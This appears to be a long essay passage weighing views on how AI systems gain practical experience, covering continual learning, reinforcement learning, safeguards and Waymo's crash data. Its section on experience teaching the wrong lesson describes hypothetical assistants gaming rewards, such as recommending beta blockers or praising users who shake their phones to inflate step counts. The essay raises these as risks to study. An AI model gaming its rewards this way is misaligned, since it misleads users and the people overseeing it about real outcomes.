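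If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day, six months of work comes to about 2.5 million words, or a little over three million tokens. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* reports that Meta advertises an input of ten million tokens for its Llama 4 model, so the words might already fit in a single input. Video would not fit, because Patel puts an hour of it at about a million tokens, and 1,000 hours of watching colleagues would take about a billion.

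Even when the material fits, a model may not use it well. AI Central cites a test called NoLiMa, in which 11 of 12 models scored less than half as well on inputs of 32,000 tokens as on short ones. Developers have since replaced many of those models, but storing long inputs is still expensive. Amodei attributes such declines to developers training models on shorter inputs than they later let users submit. Patel takes this as a warning about the whole approach. He asks why practice at office tasks would carry over to building a business if practice with short inputs does not carry over to long ones.

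### Skills that cannot be practised in a simulator

The main objection to this view, which Patel develops in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that developers can repeat as well as check. In a coding task, a thousand copies of a model can each start from an identical copy of the software. An online shop would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers build replicas. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and up to about $300,000 for one of a complex product like the messaging service Slack.

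Nobody can build a faithful replica of an electorate or a courtroom. A lawsuit, a campaign or a new company happens once, and the result may take years. Nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see what made the difference. Patel asks whether a model with unlimited simulated practice could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice in his 1948 Senate race than his own judgement, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

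Defenders reply that general skill will transfer. They argue that a founder or a trial lawyer has to find out what is going on, make a plan, notice when it is failing and try something else, and that a model can practise all of this on repeatable tasks. Amodei told Patel that "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable work is already visible, though he has a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He doubts that models will end up good only at what people turn into benchmarks and training environments.

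Neither of them gave Patel any measurements, and other observers see less transfer. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (August 2026) says that great efforts to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks do not seem to be "hugely paying off". It says models have worse judgement than an intern in many areas, even within software engineering, where they have had the most practice. Barnett and colleagues, who otherwise defend the view, doubt that rebuilding software would make a model competent at high-level management. Controlled experiments on transfer, and tests in unfamiliar environments such as ARC-AGI-3, are better evidence than impressions.

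The objection also applies to people, who cannot replay an election either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that people may learn less from many years in politics or business than they seem to, because the feedback is late and hard to interpret. A model therefore only has to match real strategists, who have learned from a few confusing cases. But people seem to learn something from a few cases, while reinforcement learning may need dozens of attempts at a task to get a single success. Patel expects simulated practice to make agents competent enough to start real work, and thinks they will then have to learn the rest by doing it.

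## The view that systems must learn from their own work

Some researchers think machines can acquire practitioners' experience, but only if they keep learning while they work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, believes current training methods miss something basic about learning. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

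Sutskever gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and fixes it, but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with models' high scores on difficult tests.

One explanation Sutskever offered is the way developers choose training tasks. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, so they have little to decide. In reinforcement learning they have to choose which tasks to build, and he thinks they often base them on the tests they want a new model to do well on. If the model generalises poorly, training on these tasks raises its scores more than its usefulness.

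Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, except that developers go further by collecting every competition problem they can find and then generating more.

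Sutskever's comparison of the two students illustrates his belief that people have an ability that models lack, but it gives no evidence that heavy practice makes a learner narrow. Someone who does very well after 100 hours of practice is probably more talented, which could explain the better career even if long practice does no harm. Sutskever himself said that the second student has the "it" factor.

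The difference in the amount of data is easier to show. Developers train leading models on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood, according to figures in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Amodei answered that evolution did part of a person's learning in advance. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, but he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. Mathematics may draw on much older abilities, though, such as language and a sense of space.

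Sutskever suspects that people learn quickly partly because they have a good **value function**, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result arrives. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A teenager learning to drive can sense how badly she is doing, and she learns in about ten hours. A model without a value function may take thousands of steps on a task and learn nothing until a program grades the result.

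Sutskever connects this sense to emotion. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Stuart Dreyfus also thought that feelings guide learning, but Sutskever treats emotion as a signal that a machine could have in another form. He doesn't think a value function would be enough, because he believes it only speeds up what reinforcement learning can already do. He said he had ideas about what would make models generalise better but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them.

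He wants to build a system that resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expects it to take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

### Learning from consequences

The best-known plan for such a system comes from David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and his former teacher Rich Sutton. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that AI systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know. They describe agents, meaning systems that act to achieve goals, with four features:

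- Their experience is a continuous stream that lasts for months or years. Most language models have short conversations and carry little from one to the next. A health assistant could instead follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice as it saw the results.
- They act in the world and observe what happens, for example by running code or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.
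- Their rewards come from the consequences of their actions. An expert can read a cake recipe and judge it, but it is better to ask the people who ate the cake.
- They can develop their own ways of reasoning and check them against reality. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more writing from the period would not have corrected it.

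The third feature matters most to their argument. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent cannot discover a good strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second neural network could choose which consequences to reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning.

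Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, a program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof worked with software that could check every step of every proof, immediately and without limit, whereas a health assistant has one user, who may take months to get fitter. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered simulated games but not open-ended problems. They believe this can now change because agents can use computers and reason in language.

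### A world too big to learn in advance

In a March 2023 talk on the "big world hypothesis", which Amii (2023) summarises, Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, gave a reason why developers could not put all this learning into the model before release. For many problems, he argued, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best possible way of acting in it. To support this, Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that two equally complex agents cannot fully model each other, and that the world contains a great many agents.

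*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the idea more formal by treating the agent as part of the environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent. Such an agent should keep updating an approximate solution as its circumstances change, a process researchers call tracking.

Suppose a small model can store only one figure for the price of housing per square metre, and it works in two districts where the true figures are £3,000 and £5,000. A fixed figure of £4,000 would be wrong by £1,000 in both. If the model spends six months in each district and keeps adjusting its figure to recent sales, it will be nearly right most of the time. A larger model could store both prices, but according to the hypothesis there are always more districts than any model can hold. However, a model that adjusts in this way would always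 be out of date if it switched districts every day.

Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, in September 2025, that people become useful in a job by meeting "their particular part of the world", including what their own colleagues and clients like, and that nobody could have taught them this in advance. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. He wants machines that can likewise replace knowledge that was true for 20 years.

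*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the rival platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same picture of reality as they grow and train on more varied data. If that is right, a model with enough varied training should be able to work in the real world without further learning. Both hypotheses may be true, but of different kinds of knowledge. Models might converge on physics or grammar and still have to learn what a particular client wants this week.

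In-context learning could also keep a model up to date with local prices. The big world hypothesis therefore implies that a system has to adapt in use, but it does not determine where the system must store what it learns. Silver and Sutton accept this in a footnote to their paper, which counts in-context learning as one way to adapt from experience. Sutton was stricter when he spoke with Sequoia Capital, where he dismissed assistants that remember facts about their users, on the grounds that "their weights never change".

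Sutton also called the use of synthetic data, training examples that a program generates, "a big mistake", for the same reason he objects to simulators. Javed added that people still have to decide which examples are good. Sutton's criticism is too sweeping. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, synthetic data seems fairly effective at filling gaps in mathematics and coding, where a model can generate many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. The criticism is stronger for Sutton's own example, what is going on in another person's mind.

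### What employees pick up

Patel, an employer, came to the same view after spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated their work five out of ten. That might have been a good start for a new employee, but the models did not get better with practice. In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements.

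A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. He thinks users who keep rewriting a model's instructions are like this teacher.

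The comparison suits some skills better than others. A written note is enough to inform a model that a client dislikes phone calls, but a video editor's sense of what will hold an audience's attention is harder to write down. Patel noticed that after he had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs, it picked up some of his taste and made better suggestions, but only until the session ended. Summaries also lost important details. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

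Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that training a model separately for each such skill would not be worthwhile. He describes a biologist who said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel agrees that a network could learn the task. But he says that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and that her next small task would need another training project, whereas a person only needs a colleague to explain what to look for.

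Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thinks that some ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that for most useful tasks something other than the inability to learn on the job is holding models back.

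Patel's June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast argues that the learning has to reach the weights, partly because of memory. When Llama 3 70B reads its input, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data per token. Its weights hold less than a tenth of a bit per token of training text, about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, the roughly three million tokens that an employee might read and hear in six months would take up about a terabyte for each user, though developers are finding ways to shrink this data. Patel also thinks that compression helps people learn, because they keep the lessons of a working day and forget most of the detail.

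Changing the weights creates a different problem, since each example changes them only slightly. The code editor Cursor has a model that suggests edits and keeps learning after release, but it learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all for the one task of predicting which edits programmers will accept. One employer's video editing will never supply that many examples. A model that learned on the job would therefore need to learn much more from each one, and researchers have proposed methods such as on-policy self-distillation and continual backpropagation to help it do so and retain what it learns.

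### What human data is worth

These authors agree that a system should keep learning after release, but disagree about where it should start. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton rejected language models even as a foundation. He argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that because they have no goal in the world, nothing in an ordinary conversation shows whether they said the right thing. He sees trial and error as the basis of all animal learning, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

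Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting. The hunt involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

Patel's other, more practical reply is that a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, and that knowledge from human writing makes early success possible. A network that started with random weights would almost never write a working program or a sound contract, so it would have nothing to learn from. Sutton pointed out that AlphaZero, a later program for Go and chess, became stronger than AlphaGo by doing without human games. But unlike most professional work, Go gives even random players some early success, because they can finish a game and one of them wins.

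By 2026 Sutton was placing less emphasis on a system's starting point. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and new learning should complement each other, but that people who valued prior knowledge had tended to neglect new learning. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. But both would train a new model from scratch, because their algorithms have to learn how quickly each weight should change while they learn about the world. Patel, by contrast, would start with today's models.

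They also disagree about how much is missing. Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology was a good enough foundation, given the right algorithms. Later that year, Sutton told Patel that no current method was good at generalising. He said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds some solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works elsewhere, so researchers have to find one by trial and error. Sutton's claim is close to the Dreyfuses' objection that examples never determine what counts as similar. It is too strong, because gradient descent did find a general method in the Markov-chain experiments when the tasks were varied enough.

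### Progress without learning on the job

Sutskever predicted that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", but a year later it has not petered out. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel, who is amazed that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have since taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

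This progress counts against the claim that models have to learn from their own work before they can do anything very difficult. It does not refute Silver and Sutton's claim that progress from human data alone was slowing, because much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts, although they do so before release. Mathematics is also easy to check and repeat, so success there is little evidence of whether models can learn one employer's preferences. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

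However, models have improved somewhat even at Patel's editing tasks. He gave them five out of ten for such work in June 2025 and about seven for choosing clips when he later spoke to Amodei. These are one user's impressions, but they suggest that better frozen models can do part of what Patel thought would require learning on the job.

Patel has also changed his mind about how long the gap will last. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032. That December he called it "super implausible" that automated researchers who lacked a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability. By November 2026 he expected models to become so good at AI research that they would soon produce generally capable successors. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his forecast that AI will match the best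 human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models learn poorly on the job, but now believes they could help invent ones that learn well.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Patel's new forecast depends on AI research having good measures of success. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that someone first has to define a measure that a system cannot game, and that this is most of the work. Her objection applies equally to agents that learn from the world. A health assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rates could learn to recommend beta blockers, a common heart medicine that lowers heart rate without improving fitness. An assistant rewarded for step counts could learn to praise users who shake their phones to raise the count.

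Silver and Sutton propose correcting the reward when people show concern. They compare this to how people change a target once they see others gaming it, and admit that it cannot guarantee good behaviour. It works best when the harm appears quickly and the user can recognise it, but a patient may be pleased with advice that damages his health ten years later.

Consequences can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. The physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands seemed to have excellent feedback, because his patients did fall ill. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples is an agent that tries to reduce global warming and is rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels. Those levels depend on so many other things that the agent could hardly tell whether its work had made a difference.

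Sutton relies on value functions to handle results that take years. A founder may wait a decade to learn whether a company has succeeded, but each sign of progress raises the estimated chance of success, and that increase rewards the steps that led to it. This method needs a good estimate, however. A chess program can correct its estimates over millions of finished games, whereas a founder sees only a few companies through to the end. An agent with a poor estimate would learn to produce encouraging signs, such as a large waiting list of customers who never buy.

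Silver and Sutton accept that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They see a safety advantage too, because a learning agent could adjust to a pandemic or a broken machine that a fixed system might fail to detect. But these adjustments would make testing harder. If a hospital approved a diagnostic system in January and the system kept learning from patients, its weights would be different by June, and the error rates measured in January might no longer apply.

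## The view that dependable AI does not need human-style experience, and the case of driving

A hospital could avoid re-testing a changing system by fixing its weights, restricting it to the cases it handles well and sending the rest to a doctor. Some engineers and researchers think AI in general will become dependable in this way. A lift doesn't need a sense of balance, because its makers decided where it can go and fitted a brake in case the cable breaks. An AI system may not need a practitioner's judgement either, if its task is narrow enough and its makers have planned for its mistakes.

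### Limits and safeguards

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a "capability-reliability gap" that keeps appearing when developers try to turn an impressive system into a useful product. They think companies can manage much of the risk with methods from system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its invoices. Following the security principle of least privilege, it could let the system pay only suppliers on an approved list. A circuit breaker could stop all payments once the day's total passed £50,000. As a fail-safe, the software could hold any invoice that matched no order, and a one-day delay would let staff cancel a payment. But these safeguards depend on someone foreseeing the kind of mistake. A false £900 invoice sent in August that copied a real order from an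 approved supplier would pass every check, though an experienced accountant might notice that the supplier never bills in that month.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring that brings people in when something looks wrong to having a person approve every action. If every action needed approval, they expect that reviewers would approve without checking, or that the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Practitioner experience would still matter in such a system, but the human supervisors would need it rather than the AI.

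In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), a reply to Patel, Nathan Lambert rejects the goal of making AI more like people. He writes that the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as it can. He expects AI systems to go on learning in some form, though not as humans do, and suggests that helping workers may be a better aim than replacing them. Part of his case is a forecast that models will get much better at picking up context, which Patel doubts. Lambert doesn't discuss the fact that a 737, though it carries far more than any bird, needs runways and air traffic control. An AI system that doesn't learn as people do may likewise need people to arrange the workplace around it.

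### Specialising a model repeatedly

Another reply to Patel is that developers can specialise a general model in stages. A legal technology company could fine-tune a model for legal work, then for English law, then for one firm and finally for that firm's property department. Users would then only have to give the model information that the fine-tuning hadn't covered, such as the details of a current case.

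Patel objected that training a model separately for every small skill would not be worthwhile. This objection is strong for a podcaster with a few editors, but a large law firm can spread the cost over thousands of staff. AI could also change the biggest professions without learning the most unusual jobs.

Some companies already work this way. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and business information, developed its own family of models without training them from scratch, and reports higher scores in most benchmark categories, with large gains in some. Baseten (2026), which sells AI infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in the question, considers this kind of specialisation "essentially solved". A company with enough data can train a model once and retrain it if conditions change. But Baseten does not think the same method can yet produce a model that acts as an employee.

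Specialising a model may also be technically difficult. Programmers once hoped to fine-tune a model on a company's code so that it would know the code in advance, but the software engineer Goedecke points out that this turned out to be surprisingly hard. A popular method of specialisation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to Transformer, this works for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

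Repeated specialisation therefore suits work that produces many examples with known right answers. It also depends on someone noticing that the last round of training is out of date, which was Hubert Dreyfus's point about the oil crisis.

### How a robotaxi manages without a human driver's experience

Driverless taxis are the best test of this view, because they do skilled work among the public and have a long record of results. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has the largest record. It opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute (IIHS) is a research body that US insurers fund.

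Waymo's cars do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. No car can yet drive itself anywhere, in any weather. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall. The company can avoid some distribution shifts by restricting where and when its cars drive, whereas someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car elsewhere and drive it in a snowstorm.

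When a Waymo car encounters a confusing or uncommon situation, it can send a request to a person in a control centre for more information about its surroundings. The company says the car remains in control of the driving, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with industry practice. But the low crash rates were achieved with these people's help, so they don't measure what the software could do alone.

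To test its system on rare events, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Sutton and Javed's objection that the world is more complex than any simulator applies here too, because engineers can only simulate events that have happened or that they have imagined. But the objection is weaker for driving than for election campaigns, because the movements of cars and pedestrians over a few seconds are much easier to model.

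Self-driving cars can pool their experience. When a human driver nearly hits a cyclist behind a parked van, only that driver learns from it. If a Waymo car has the same near miss, its sensors record it, engineers can replay it with a faster cyclist or a wider van, and the next software release can improve every car. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so the fleet has driven about 450 times as far, not counting simulation.

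No human driver has anything comparable, but the fleet needed far more practice than Sutskever's teenager, who learns to drive in about ten hours. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loop in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. This loop took more than two decades because each expansion had to be small enough to be safe, whereas AlphaZero completed a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself.

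Waymo's record is poor evidence that dependable AI can do without experience, because its safety figures combine many software releases, and each release could draw on what cars running earlier ones encountered on the road. Sutton would want the cars to change their own weights during a journey, but the company learns from their driving even if they don't.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault. The figures below cover all 271.3 million driverless miles.

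| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in crashes with injuries was 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

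Waymo builds the human figures from police reports and estimates of miles driven, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. This correction makes Waymo look slightly better. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

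Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. But an airbag can go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction.

The company's own numbers are more trustworthy because IIHS also checked the comparison, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would normally have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

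The results for individual cities are less stable. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but the two figures cover different periods, and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while its own cars have similar rates in both cities, 0.67 and 0.86. Most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes from the estimated human crash rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that such comparisons are only as valid as their benchmarks and how closely they match place and conditions.

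These results may not apply to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven, which US rules do not require companies to publish. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate a rate for any of Waymo's rivals.

### Which human drivers count

The main dispute is whether to compare self-driving cars with the average driver, since that average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo is safer than human drivers but calls that "an unlivable standard". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. Phil Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, would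 compare them with a "careful and competent" driver who also adjusts to the context.

An accident in January 2026 shows how the standards differ. Near a school in Southern California, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked vehicle. The child reportedly had minor injuries. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* recounts that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six, and that Waymo said its simulation suggested a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. By Koopman's standard, it also matters whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

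Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully. But Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human average, so to match it, careful drivers would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. The gap is nearly as large when Waymo is compared only with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

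There is still too little evidence about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 in 271 million miles, but would have about a 7% chance of having none by luck. That chance would fall to 5% at 300 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

People also disagree about whether statistics can settle the matter. A 2017 RAND Corporation study, cited by Semafor, estimated that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are much better, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a reply that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds both arguments compelling.

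### Failures in unusual situations

An average over millions of ordinary miles can hide poor performance in rare situations. In May 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars after some had repeatedly driven into chains, gates and similar barriers, Semafor reported. A robotaxi recall can be just a software update.

School buses proved harder for Waymo's cars. US drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and puts out its stop sign. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The school district in Austin then reported about 20 similar cases since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. The district reported further cases, and the National Transportation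 Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and without a count of the buses the cars encountered, nobody can tell whether the cars did so more often. The failure of the first correction is more telling. A company can send a new rule to every car overnight, but it also has to find out whether the cars now recognise every situation where the rule applies, and until it does, the whole fleet shares the fault.

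On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers could not keep up. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. It then changed the software to give cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross with less help, and said it would improve its emergency procedures.

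The safeguard failed because Waymo had designed it for a smaller fleet whose cars needed help at different times. A power cut also confuses human drivers, but they do not all have to wait for the same control room. Most of the harm would also be missing from the safety comparison, which counts crashes and so would not include a car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything.

A default that is usually safe can sometimes be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes how the robotaxi rolled another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a collision, but a human driver who knew that someone was under the car would probably have stayed still. General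 Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

In these cases, people noticed the problem and changed the software, as Dreyfus said they would have to. Waymo's injury figures suggest that this approach can be good enough for driving if dangerous surprises are rare and the company corrects them quickly.

### Work with looser limits and slower feedback

Driving has several features that make this approach easier. Millions of drivers do roughly the same task on public roads, and crashes are usually obvious at once. When the right action is unclear, a car can often slow down or stop. A doctor has no equally safe default, because a patient with sepsis may die if treatment is delayed.

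Fleet learning would also be harder to arrange for office work. Two companies may want the same kind of report done differently, for reasons neither has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to need a separate feedback loop for each industry, and sometimes for each organisation. Privacy rules may stop developers from pooling the results, particularly in healthcare.

Proving reliability would also take longer. Suppose a law firm wants to be 95% confident that an AI system makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than 1% of its merger contracts. It would need about 300 contracts without such a mistake, by the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes. A firm that handled 20 mergers a year would need 15 years, during which it would have replaced the system many times, and a badly drafted clause might not cause trouble until even later. Testing on old contracts would be quicker, but somebody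 would first have to decide what counts as a good contract, and competent lawyers disagree about that.

Quick feedback puts pressure on companies to be careful, as well as helping them improve their software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise and Uber, which they consider less careful than Waymo, both gave up on robotaxis, and they think safety was part of the reason. When a car hits someone, the public knows whom to blame. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms have done. A system that gave slightly bad pension advice might be more like social media than a robotaxi, because its customers would not find out that the advice was bad for decades.

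Dependable AI may still be possible in less bounded work. A company can often break a job into smaller tasks, automate those with clear limits and leave the rest to its staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the open-ended parts of a job will be automated last.

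Even driving for a living involves more than driving. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers, on their other tasks, which include keeping food at the right temperature, checking that loads are secure, making repairs, talking to customers and dealing with paperwork. Levy expects machines to take over some of these tasks, but much later than motorway driving.

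## How single-task models perform in new conditions

Proponents of all four views predict that a model trained on one task will lose accuracy when conditions change, but they suggest different remedies. Hubert Dreyfus thought people would have to notice each failure and retrain the model. Supporters of broad training would expect more varied examples to make failures rarer. Advocates of continual learning would let the model keep adjusting to local cases. Engineers who rely on limits and safeguards would test the model at each new site and use it only where it performed well.

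Medicine is a good field for comparing these remedies because researchers have often tested models at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The best-known studies date from 2018 to 2021. They are too old to show what AI can do now, but they explain how a model can pass its tests and then fail at another hospital.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position as a shortcut. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels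 would also have fitted the training pictures, so the pictures alone didn't indicate which rule the researchers wanted.

The usual test misses such shortcuts because developers create it by setting aside a random part of their data, so any cue that works in training also works in the test. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If most photographs of cows show grass, most of the next million will too, and a network can still use the grass to identify the cow.

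Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

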